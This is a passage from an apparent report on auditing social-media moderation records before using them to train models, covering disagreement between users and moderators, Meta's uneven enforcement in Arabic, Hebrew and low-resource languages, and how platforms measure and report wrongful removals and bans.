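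In the r/ChangeMyView study, users marked far more comments as violations once they had seen the rules, and for most rules the share came close to the share that moderators removed. So much of the difference in strictness may come from users not knowing the rules. But the correlation between users' judgments and moderators' decisions rose only slightly, so seeing the rules did little to help users pick out the same comments as moderators. Users could also think a comment broke a rule and still not want it removed.

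The evidence that users had no single standard is stronger. For the rule about challenging the poster, about 36% of individual answers favoured removal. If two users had answered independently, both would have favoured removing about 13% of the comments, and the actual figure was also 13%. Knowing one user's answer therefore did not help predict another's, and no moderator could have consistently satisfied both. Users agreed more on misuse of deltas, where both favoured removal about three times as often as chance would predict. They also agreed with moderators most on that rule.

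The study had only two ratings per comment, so it can't show whether users held firm but opposing views or answered in a hurry. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that some answers may have been gut reactions. Asking the same people again a month later would help distinguish the two, since hurried answers would change more often than settled ones.

A researcher can also check whether the disagreement follows group lines. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that, in several data sets of toxicity and hate speech labels, annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently explain part of the polarisation. Carelessness alone is unlikely to produce such a split. However, few data sets have enough annotators per item for a thorough test.

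A small pilot survey on r/ChangeMyView suggests that moderators share a standard more than users do, although *The Gray Area* (2026) describes disagreement among moderators across Reddit. If moderators do share a standard, individual errors alone can't explain their low agreement with users.

### Whether users' opinions should decide

There is a strong case for relying on users to determine whether a norm exists, because a few moderators can't establish one just by enforcing a rule that members don't expect each other to follow. But members have no special authority over whether a model should adopt the norm, since a forum might sincerely share a norm of mocking immigrants.

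Moderators may therefore be right to overrule their members. Koshy and colleagues note that a community may reasonably put protecting minority groups ahead of agreeing with its users. Suppose a forum has 90 men and 10 women, and someone posts a sexist joke. Five men and nine women object. If moderators remove the joke, they go against 86% of the members, and a survey would show that the removal matches opinion poorly. If they allow such jokes until all the women leave, 94% of the remaining members will find the joke acceptable.

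*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) finds that majority voting among annotators also discards useful information when people from the targeted group are a minority of the raters, and recommends modelling their ratings explicitly. It also warns that annotation exposes these raters to slurs and threats aimed at people like themselves. At a minimum, they should be able to opt in, and should receive fair pay and mental health support.

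Outsiders who try to protect a group can misjudge what its members find harmful. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the targeted group rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A well-meaning moderator could therefore leave up posts that hurt one group and remove posts that another finds harmless. Members of the same group can also disagree, so one annotator can't speak for all of them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes to reclaimed slurs, insults that members of a group have adopted for their own use, vary within the affected communities.

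Sometimes the minority is a single person. The professionals blocked a doxxing comment that 78% of the AOL users would have published. Such a comment does most readers no harm, but the person it exposes may face harassment. The users saw the comment without context and may not have recognised the danger. Even if they had, majority support for publishing it would not settle whether a model should reveal someone's private details.

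A developer still shouldn't assume that moderators who overrule their members are protecting someone. Reddit's moderators removed a far larger share of comments attacking moderators than of misogynistic comments. Protection is a credible explanation for a particular set of removals if people in the targeted group, asked separately, also object to those posts.

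## Checking enforcement across languages and dialects

The moderators and members of r/ChangeMyView disagreed about comments they could all read. On a global platform, a reviewer may not know the dialect of a post, and the moderation software may have been trained on very few examples of it. If these problems are more common in some languages than in others, the same rule will produce very different enforcement records for different groups of speakers.

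### Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem escalated into fighting between Israel and Hamas, the group that governed Gaza. Many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board recommended an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias, and Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to do it. BSR's review, published in September 2022, used internal data, individual cases and interviews with Meta staff and affected users.

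BSR found that Meta wrongly removed posts by both Palestinians and Israelis, and missed incitement in both Arabic and Hebrew. Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic than in Hebrew, but violations that stayed up were a bigger problem in Hebrew.

One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and its systems flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. The Arabic classifier was also probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. Palestinian Arabic is less common, and BSR thought the training data probably reproduced the mistakes of reviewers who lacked the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge. A developer who trains a new model on those reviewers' decisions would reproduce the same mistakes.

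Staffing also affected enforcement. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. Hebrew reviewers usually understood what they read, because Hebrew varies less and most of its speakers live in Israel, but Meta had lost some of these reviewers in the weeks before the crisis. On peak days cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in both languages.

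The best-known error involved a list of blocked hashtags. Someone in Meta's outsourced operations added #AlAqsa to it while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. This hid the hashtag from search results just after Israeli police had entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, when many people were using the hashtag to discuss the mosque.

Wrongful removals also gave users strikes, which could make their accounts harder to find and their later posts less visible. The strikes stayed in place unless the user appealed. A developer who treats account penalties as separate evidence of bad conduct would therefore count some wrongful removals twice.

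BSR found no evidence that Meta intended to harm either group, and called the bias unintentional. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights organisations welcomed the review but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". A wrong label has the same effect on a model whether or not the bias was intended, though intent matters for judging Meta.

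Meta (2025) reported in its final update on BSR's recommendations that it had launched a system in November 2024 to detect Arabic dialects and prioritise posts for the moderators most likely to understand them. Meta expects this to reduce errors, but the update includes no measurements. Meta also decided not to track how much hateful content targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims.

### What pooled records would suggest about speakers

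BSR could not work out how much Arabic or Hebrew content Meta should have removed, because no data existed on how much violating content each country produced. Without that figure, a high removal rate has several possible explanations:

removal rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false removal rate

The false removal rate is the share of acceptable posts that the platform removes. Suppose users write 100,000 posts in each of two languages, and 2% of the posts in each break the rule. The platform removes 80% of violations and 1% of acceptable posts in one language, and 20% of violations and 0.1% of acceptable posts in the other.

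| | Over-enforced language | Under-enforced language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations removed | 1,600 | 400 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 980 | 98 |
| Total removed | 2,580 | 498 |
| Violations labelled "kept" | 400 | 1,600 |

A model trained on the pooled records would learn to rate posts in the over-enforced language as about five times as likely to be unacceptable, although both groups break the rule equally often. Almost the same totals would appear if 5% of posts in one language and 0.8% in the other broke the rule, and the platform treated the languages identically. In that case, recall would be 50% and the false removal rate 0.1% in both languages. The enforcement record can't show which explanation is correct.

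A developer might try to fix this by taking equal numbers of removed and kept posts from each language. The training data would then have the same removal rate in both languages, but many labels would still be wrong. In the over-enforced language, 38% of the posts labelled "removed" broke no rule, compared with 20% in the other.

A moderation filter trained on these labels would send too many harmless Arabic posts to review and let too much Hebrew incitement through. A chatbot trained on them might treat a mention of Al-Aqsa as a warning sign, or accept a threat in Hebrew that it would reject in Arabic. Since multilingual models can carry associations from one language to another, it might also respond cautiously to an English question about the mosque.

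### The ban on "shaheed"

Sometimes the rule itself restricts speakers of one language more than others. Until 2024, Meta removed any post that used the Arabic word "shaheed" for a person on its list of dangerous individuals. The usual English translation is "martyr", and Meta treated the word as praise. But according to the Oversight Board, Arabic speakers also use it for people who die serving their country, in natural disasters or as victims of political violence, and in some Muslim communities it is a personal name. Many other languages have borrowed it.

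The ban had no exception for reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation, so Meta could remove a newspaper's post for quoting mourners who called a dead commander a shaheed. Meta told the Board that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

A classifier would have trouble learning where this ban stopped. It applied only to people on Meta's secret list, and the text of a post doesn't show whether the dead man was on it. Integrity Institute's *Comment on Meta’s Approach to the Term “Shaheed”* warned that automated systems would learn to over-enforce, based on the word itself or on common names that also appear on the list. The digital rights group SMEX says Meta won't disclose which terms it bans outright, so a developer can't easily look for other words with the same problem.

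Checking these removals against the rules would not reveal the problem either. A reviewer who removed the newspaper's post applied the policy correctly, even if Arabic speakers saw nothing wrong with the word.

In March 2024 the Board recommended ending the ban. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) records that the company agreed in July, after testing the proposed rule on real posts. Under that rule, Meta removes a post that calls a listed person a shaheed only if the post breaks another rule or contains a signal of violence: an image of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an event Meta has designated as violent. Even then, news reports and condemnation can stay up.

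According to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), the Board's data team found that the number of daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose 19.5% after the change. This increase doesn't measure how many posts Meta had wrongly removed, because it covers only widely seen posts and news events could also have increased use of the word.

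Some groups opposed a looser rule. CyberWell objects in *Shaheed* that it would leave prohibited content online. The Board accepted that extremists sometimes use "shaheed" to glorify killers, but it argued that Meta's other rules already cover glorification. For a training set, the safest course is to treat the old removals as evidence of Meta's former rule and have Arabic speakers label the posts again.

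### Separating misapplied rules from disputed ones

Arabic speakers who reject a removal may think that Meta misapplied its rule, or they may object to the rule itself. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked about both. Starting on 23 May 2021, they collected Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, through a form where users could submit their own. After discarding incomplete responses, they had 448 posts. About 82% concerned the conflict, including 41% about Palestinian armed groups, political groups and their leaders.

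Ten annotators from Arab countries judged each post without knowing that Facebook had removed it. They compared it with short Arabic summaries of Facebook's rules, then gave their own opinion on whether it should be removed. To check the annotators' attention, the researchers mixed in 50 posts with obvious answers and excluded anyone who got fewer than 80% of them right.

Of the 4,480 judgments, 59.4% were that the post broke no rules and 71.2% that it did not need to be removed. The table combines the two answers by assuming that nobody wanted to remove a post they considered within the rules. If some people did, the middle row's share would be higher and the bottom row's lower.

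| Annotator's judgment | Share of judgments | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The post breaks no rule | 59.4% | Facebook misapplied the rule |
| The post breaks a rule but should stay up | 11.8% | The annotator disputes the rule |
| The post breaks a rule and should come down | 28.8% | The annotator accepts the rule and the decision |

The top row probably also includes some disputed rules. Annotators had one-sentence summaries, not Facebook's full policy or its list of banned groups. None of the ten wanted to remove a prayer for Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, which they saw as ordinary decency. A reviewer at Meta could have correctly removed it as praise for a listed person. By contrast, Facebook probably misread a post that told Muslim women to seek knowledge, on the grounds that an ignorant woman means an ignorant nation. Magdy and colleagues suggest that Facebook's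 software mistook the post for hate speech against women.

The annotators supported many removals. They were much more likely to see a violation in posts attacking Jews, religious groups or LGBTQ people than in posts supporting Palestinians. Eight of the ten would have removed a curse on Jews, and all ten would have removed an insult to Indians. These removals are better candidates for teaching a norm than removals of posts supporting Palestinian groups, because people who rejected most of Facebook's decisions agreed with these ones.

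Annotators also agreed with one another more about whether a post broke the rules than about whether it should be removed. Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people, was .52 for rule-breaking and .37 for removal. For 53% of posts, at least seven of the ten annotators found no breach, and for another 33%, at least seven found one. A developer could relabel those posts with some confidence, but would need to record the disagreement about the rest.

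These figures are not an error rate for Facebook's Arabic moderation, because users chose which posts to submit, and people are more likely to submit a removal they resent. One of the researchers shared the form with about 10,000 Facebook followers during a public campaign against the company, and 93% of participants called Facebook "highly biased". Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine, while 44% came from Egypt.

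The study also had no non-Arab annotators and no Hebrew posts, so it can't show whether Arabic speakers disagree with Facebook more than other users do. On r/ChangeMyView, where there was no language barrier, English speakers would also have kept most of the reported comments that moderators removed. Comparing Arabic with Hebrew would require random samples of removed posts in both languages from Meta's records.

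### Languages with little data and few reviewers

Enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew has had an independent review. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares four less-studied cases for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. The cases are the Maghrebi Arabic of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia; Kiswahili in East Africa; Tamil in India and Sri Lanka; and Quechua, a group of indigenous languages in the Andes. The researchers interviewed moderators, company staff, activists and users, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

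All four are low-resource languages, meaning developers lack good data for training software in them. Tamil is low-resource despite having about 80 million speakers. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. They found that standard methods of preparing text, designed mainly for English, cause errors in all four. In Swahili, for example, "I like" is *ninapenda* and "I don't like" is *sipendi*, so software that cuts verbs down to their stems can erase the negation.

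Human reviewers often lack the knowledge to correct such errors. Elswah and colleagues found that Tunisian moderators might have to judge posts from the Gulf, in a dialect they knew less well. Most Kiswahili moderators were Kenyan, partly because outsourcing firms hired locally to avoid visa problems. As a result, Kenyans judged most Tanzanian posts. Companies also expected a few Quechua speakers to cover varieties that differ greatly and have no settled spelling.

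Moderators reported having to review 700 to 1,000 cases a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each. A moderator who sees an unfamiliar expression has little time to find out what it means.

Machine translation adds another source of error. Some moderators reviewed Tamil posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them the original language. They couldn't tell whether an odd or threatening phrase came from the user or from the translation. A training set would pair the moderator's label with the Tamil text, although the moderator had judged the English translation.

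Translating moderation rules can cause platforms to miss abuse. Companies translated their policies from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. The lists of offensive terms included concepts that meant little in Quechua, and moderators left up some harmful Quechua posts because the terms in them had no Spanish equivalent and no rule clearly covered them. Some users chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left it unmoderated. A model trained on the resulting labels could learn that abuse is acceptable in Quechua.

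More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Thakur (2026) studied comments about Quechua women influencers on TikTok and YouTube during 2025 and found that users attacked the women over their race, gender and language. He concluded that the platforms' AI tools perform worse in Quechua and that their rules and reporting systems fail to protect these women.

In the survey by Elswah and colleagues, 58% of Tamil respondents had experienced a removal or restriction, compared with 42% of Quechua respondents, 41% of Maghrebi Arabic respondents and 22% of Kiswahili respondents. We can't use these figures to rank the languages by how accurately platforms enforce their rules, since users don't always know whether they broke one. The Quechua group also included people who post only in Spanish, so its 42% doesn't measure how platforms treat Quechua text.

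Even reviewers who know the dialect can produce contradictory labels if a platform's rules vary by country. TikTok moderators said they would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but allow it if it came from Tunisia. TikTok let Kenyan but not Tanzanian creators post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant. A data set that records that a video is in Arabic or Kiswahili, but not which country it came from, would label the same kind of video as both allowed and removed. Moderators also often forgot which version of a rule applied where.

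A shortage of reviewers can also stop a platform from correcting its mistakes. In one Oversight Board case, two human reviewers wrongly found that a post broke Meta's rules on terrorist organisations. Meta placed it in a queue for possible errors, but the queue had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers and none of them opened the post. Meta restored it only after the Board chose the case. Without the Board, a developer would have received a "removed" label that two reviewers had confirmed.

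### Accuracy by EU language

Accuracy figures for each language would help a developer find such problems. The DSA requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy of their automated moderation by official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that most platforms did not fully comply in their reports on the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy figures |
|---|---|
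| Facebook and Instagram | All 24 official EU languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages or by country (the audit contradicts itself) |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube | By country |
| Pinterest | None |

The audit counts LinkedIn among the platforms that reported by language, but later criticises it for reporting by country. A developer would need to check LinkedIn's own file before using its figures.

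The audit publishes only overall scores for each platform, which can hide large differences between languages. Facebook's overall recall was 0.52. That would be the result if 80% of the violations in its test data were in languages with a recall of 0.6 and the rest were in languages with a recall of 0.2. A developer who applied 0.52 to every language would then badly underestimate how many violations in the lower-recall languages are labeled "kept".

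Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of posts, so it used countries instead. But a figure for Belgium combines posts in Dutch, French and German, and one for Germany includes posts in Turkish and Arabic.

The number of moderators who speak a language doesn't show how much time they spend reviewing posts in it. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, although only 4% work exclusively in it. Some of its Spanish and Portuguese moderators also review posts from outside the EU, so the number of Spanish speakers doesn't show how much time they spend on posts from Spain.

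Even perfect compliance would leave out Arabic, Hebrew, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, because none of them is an official EU language. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish comparable results across languages or regions for the classifiers that enforce its rules on dangerous organisations, but Meta declined in 2024. For these languages, a developer has to measure the errors directly.

### A procedure for auditing a data set

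The audit below combines the sampling methods used to estimate prevalence with the separate questions that Magdy and colleagues asked. It needs the text of both removed and kept posts, so the public EU database is not enough.

1. Identify the language, dialect and country of each post. Fluent speakers should check a sample, because software may mistake Quechua for Spanish or treat all Arabic as one language. Posts that mix languages need their own group.

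2. Trace how posts in each group reached a decision. Count how many posts software flagged, users reported and people reviewed, and how many the platform removed under each rule. Where the records allow, note whether the reviewer knew the dialect or read a translation. A group with many software removals and few human reviews needs particular attention.

3. Draw random samples of removed and kept posts from each group. About 385 removed posts per group are enough to estimate precision to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The margin for the difference between two groups is wider, at about 7 points. Violations are rare among kept posts, so those samples need to be larger or stratified by a classifier's score.

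4. Ask several speakers of the dialect to judge each post without knowing the outcome. They should see the thread and the full rule in force on the date of the decision. Ask separately whether the post broke that rule, whether the platform should have removed it, and whether most people in their community would consider it unacceptable. For posts that attack a group, include members of that group among the annotators.

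5. Check that annotators in different languages apply similar standards. Bilingual annotators can judge posts from both languages in the original. Translated posts can supplement this check, but Magdy and colleagues caution that translation may lose cultural context.

6. Estimate prevalence, precision, recall and the false removal rate for each group, with margins of error. Compare posts about similar subjects from the same period, since a language whose speakers are living through a war will have a different mix of posts. If two languages have similar prevalence but very different removal rates, enforcement explains the gap.

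7. Look for words that strongly predict removal, especially names, places and religious terms. Have speakers judge posts that use each word in different senses. This would reveal a problem like the one with "shaheed", even where reviewers followed the rules.

8. Test the trained model on matched sentences. Fluent speakers could write the same expression of grief, political slogan and direct threat in Arabic and Hebrew, changing the names and places to suit. If the model accepts the grief in one language and rejects it in the other, it has probably learned the platform's uneven enforcement.

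The results should determine how the developer uses each group's labels. If precision is low, fluent speakers need to relabel the removed posts before the developer trains on them. If recall is low, the developer should treat the group's never-reviewed posts as unlabelled. If a dialect has too few posts for a reliable estimate, the developer should leave its labels out of training until more data is available. Using a related dialect's error rate instead would assume that the platform treats the two dialects alike.

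## Estimating how many decisions are wrong

If auditors reject one removal in ten, a developer still doesn't know how many labels to change. Some of the rejected removals may be clear mistakes, while others may involve posts that two careful reviewers would disagree about.

### What "wrong" can mean

People could object to the removal of Marta's post about flat tyres on quite different grounds.

The reviewer may have misapplied the rule. If the policy exempts obvious jokes and she overlooked the exemption, almost any trained colleague who read the thread would restore the post.

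Reviewers may also reasonably disagree. The policy might ban only "serious" encouragement of damage, and half the team might think Marta's post was serious enough to break it. If a colleague then restores the post, the first decision wasn't necessarily a mistake.

People may instead dispute the rule itself. Every reviewer might agree that the policy covers jokes, while the cyclists think it shouldn't. More reviewers would uphold the removal, as they would have upheld Facebook's removals of posts containing "shaheed".

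A second reviewer can correct a label only if the rule was misapplied, so a developer needs to know which problem each disputed label has. Asking several reviewers about the same post helps identify the problem. If p is the share of trained reviewers who would remove the post, two of them working independently will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% if p is 5% or 95%, and 50% if p is 50%. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests a borderline post, and near-unanimous rejection of a removal suggests a misapplied rule. To learn whether the rule itself is disputed, a developer has to ask the people it governs, as the r/ChangeMyView survey did.

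A single error rate doesn't show these differences. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 removed posts, 840 clearly broke the rule, 40 clearly didn't, and 120 are borderline posts that divide reviewers evenly. Auditors who judge every clear case correctly would count the 40 clear mistakes and about 60 of the borderline removals as errors, and report a precision of 90%. A second team would report about the same precision but count a different set of about 60 borderline removals as errors. Both audits would find about 100 errors, but the developer could confidently relabel only the 40 clear mistakes.

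### Disputes among Reddit moderators

*The Gray Area*, published in January 2026, looks for disagreement in 4.3 million approvals and removals from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years. It counts a comment as disputed if at least two moderators, one of which could be a bot, took opposing actions on it. By this measure, about one in seven cases was disputed. Bots were involved in 46% of the disputes, and the other 54% were between people.

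It isn't clear what the "one in seven" is a share of. The paper describes it as a share of actions in one place and of cases in another. The researchers divided 578,251 by the total number of actions, but those actions concerned only about 3.7 million comments. If the 578,251 are also actions, moderators disputed at most about 8% of comments, because every dispute takes at least two actions. If they are comments, the share is about 16%.

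The paper also reports that in 87% of disputes a bot acted first and a person acted last. This can't be a share of all disputes, since 54% of them involved no bot. It could be a share of the disputes that did involve one, which would be about 40% of all disputes. In 93% of these bot-then-person sequences, a bot removed the comment and a person approved it immediately afterwards.

Many of these bot removals were mistakes by keyword filters. One filter, meant to block discussion of transgender topics, searched for "tren" and removed a comment containing the word "entrenched". Another treated "europoor" as a racist term and removed a comment by someone who was joking about himself. A second reviewer can easily fix such errors, but only if someone checks the removals. In some political communities, a filter for the word "idiot" removed comments by people describing themselves. Moderators rarely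 reversed these removals, which left wrong labels that nobody had disputed.

The logs can also contain disputes that have nothing to do with a comment's wording. Almost 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing a whole thread. If one moderator removes a thread and another restores it, every comment in it may count as disputed.

Disagreements were often about behaviour that has to be judged by its intent. Among comments with a usable reason in the log, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and about 5% of undisputed ones. Formatting violations, which leave less room for interpretation, were more common among undisputed cases.

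The researchers treated the last action in each case as the correct one. Moderators who reversed a colleague's action had served 51 days longer than that colleague on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 65), which the researchers interpret as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But 51 days is a small difference among moderators who may have served for years. A senior moderator can also win a dispute through rank, so a developer who keeps only the last action for training may not be keeping the correct one.

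The study also tested how well six language models could predict the final action. It scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals, on which a coin toss gets about 0.5 at best. Llama 70B, which the study judged best, scored 0.61 on undisputed decisions by people, 0.59 on disputes involving a bot and 0.51 on disputes between people. Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could read the thread, which these models couldn't. But where experienced moderators are evenly divided, there is no consensus for a better model to find.

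These results may not apply to the rest of Reddit. All 24 communities had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial, including r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The data also end in November 2022, because the researchers wanted to exclude any changes after ChatGPT's release.

### What Meta's percentages measure

Companies don't publish logs of disputes among their own reviewers, so outsiders depend on the error rates the companies report. In January 2025, while announcing that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and says it excludes action against large-scale spam attacks.

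Meta has since published several other figures in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and, most recently, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The table converts precision into error rates.

| Period | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10% to 20% wrong | Removals, excluding large-scale spam attacks |
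| First quarter of 2025 | Down by half | Number of mistakes in the United States |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Down by more than 75% | Mistakes in the United States since the effort began |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% wrong on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | Removals worldwide |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 0.1% | All content posted on both platforms |
| End of June 2026 | About 9% wrong on Facebook, about 8% on Instagram | Removals worldwide |

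The two sets of figures for the third quarter of 2025 describe the same mistakes. The 0.1% looks small because it's a share of everything people posted, and Meta left up over 99% of that. For a developer training on removals, the relevant figure is the error rate among removals, which is about one in ten. Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

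The American figures are harder to use because they give the fall in mistakes without an error rate. If a company cuts its removals from 1,000,000 to 250,000 and 15% are wrong both times, its mistakes fall by 75% but its labels are no more reliable. Meta acted on far less hate speech in 2025, so some of the fall in its mistakes may have come from removing less.

An overall error rate mainly reflects the most common kind of removal. Meta says in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that it acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If Meta were right about 92% of 300 million spam removals and only 60% of 8 million removals for violence, its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta measures precision separately for different kinds of violation when it estimates the number of mistakes, but its headline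 figures combine them. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to the removals that matter most for social norms, such as those for threats and insults.

We also can't compare the latest figures directly with the December 2024 estimate, which excluded large spam attacks. Meta mentions no such exclusion when it describes its newer measure. The 0.96 precision that Facebook reported under the DSA has a different base from both, because it covers only automated systems.

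All of these figures also depend on what Meta counts as a mistake. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff sample the content Meta acted on and label each item again under Meta's policies. Two people may review an item, with a third to break a tie. Borderline posts will therefore add to the error rate, as in the imaginary audit, but disagreement over the rules themselves won't, because the reviewers judge only whether a post broke the rule.

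The standard reviewers apply can also change, even for the same posts. Meta reported a higher prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and bullying on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, but attributed the increases largely to new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Precision also depends on reviewers' judgments.

Averages can also hide a brief rise in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in the last quarter of 2025 that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period". Meta doesn't give the dates, so a developer with records from that quarter couldn't tell which ones to leave out.

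### Wrongful account bans

Meta's precision figures cover content, so they don't show how often it wrongly bans an account. Oversight Board member Michael McConnell says Meta disables billions of accounts a year. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, he accepts that many of these bans are legitimate but calls many others inexplicable.

Some of the mistakes have a known cause. In summer 2025, Meta admitted that a "technical error" had wrongly deleted some Facebook Groups but denied wider problems, according to October Gallery's *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*.

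The 2026 cases show how hard it can be to correct a ban. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several that The New York Times investigated. In March, Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with her husband, for breaking its rules on fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her that she couldn't request another review. If software decides an appeal, it may repeat the original mistake, so a rejected appeal isn't always independent evidence that the ban was correct.

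After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got her accounts back only after the Times intervened. In a case like this, a platform could correctly judge that a post broke its rules but wrongly blame the account's owner for it.

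Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. This may be a fair defence of the new tools, but it doesn't help a developer whose training data come from the older ones.

A correct ban can also leave errors in the record. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) was the Board's first review of a permanent ban. An Instagram user with over 70,000 followers had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta didn't review the threats promptly. The journalist complained to employees she knew, and when they first escalated her complaint, Meta removed only a post calling her a "whore". After a second escalation, Meta found the threats and banned the account.

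The Board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta had reached it. If a developer had copied the data before the second review, their copy would have labelled two clear threats against a journalist as "kept". The journalist had contacts at Meta, but most people who receive threats don't, so many similar posts may never get a second review.

The Board also found that Meta's rules on bans were unclear and partly contradictory. According to one page, a user could lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, but according to another, the threshold was ten. For bans over serious safety risks, reviewers considered broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board warned that reviewers using such factors could reach very different decisions. An auditor would then have trouble telling whether a reviewer had made a mistake, because the rules wouldn't clearly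 settle the case.

More than 750 people and organisations sent the Board comments that met its requirements. Many wrote that Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted, or that they couldn't appeal. Like other complaints, these comments are evidence of recurring problems, but they aren't enough to calculate an error rate.

Labelling is also difficult when the violation is in an account's profile rather than its posts. Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a case, announced on 2 December 2026, about an Instagram account with Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture and a racial slur in its name. Meta told the Board that the account had posted nothing else. A data set containing only posts would include the ban but none of the material that led to it.

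### The suspension of No Kings

Some suspensions have nothing to do with what a user wrote. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of action. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the account was down for about 90 minutes, according to the organisers, and that its administrators couldn't get back in for several hours.

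That day Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said instead that Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) puts the tool's speed at about four times that of a person browsing. Stone apologised and wrote that the bursts of activity had looked like automated traffic, in a statement quoted in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (Torff, 2026).

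The first explanation was about how much the account published, and the second was about how fast a tool read. Neither was about unacceptable content in the coalition's posts. But a developer who collected suspended accounts that afternoon and labelled their posts as misconduct would have taught a model to avoid calls to protest or vote early. If Meta had recorded the cause as "unusual activity", a later correction might never have reached the training set.

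*Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that the coalition also said other No Kings posts seemed restricted, and that the Oversight Board criticised Meta for removing content about the movement and about Brazil's election. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of limiting his reach. Meta again blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which made this explanation less convincing. Lula's opponent later complained of unfair treatment too.

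Errors that fall more heavily on one side are worse for training than errors spread evenly, whatever their cause. A "technical error" may not be random, so developers should compare error rates for similar posts by opposing candidates or movements.

### Language models take over review

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for enforcement. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to Financial Times reporting that Wallace cites. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the change also covers advertising.

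Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. The 13% is a relative reduction, so if people got 10 decisions in 100 wrong, the models would get 8.7 wrong. Neither Wallace nor Constantin reports which decisions Meta compared or who judged which were wrong. If Meta's own experts supplied the reference answers, the comparison measures how well the models and the reviewers follow Meta's rules, including the disputed ones.

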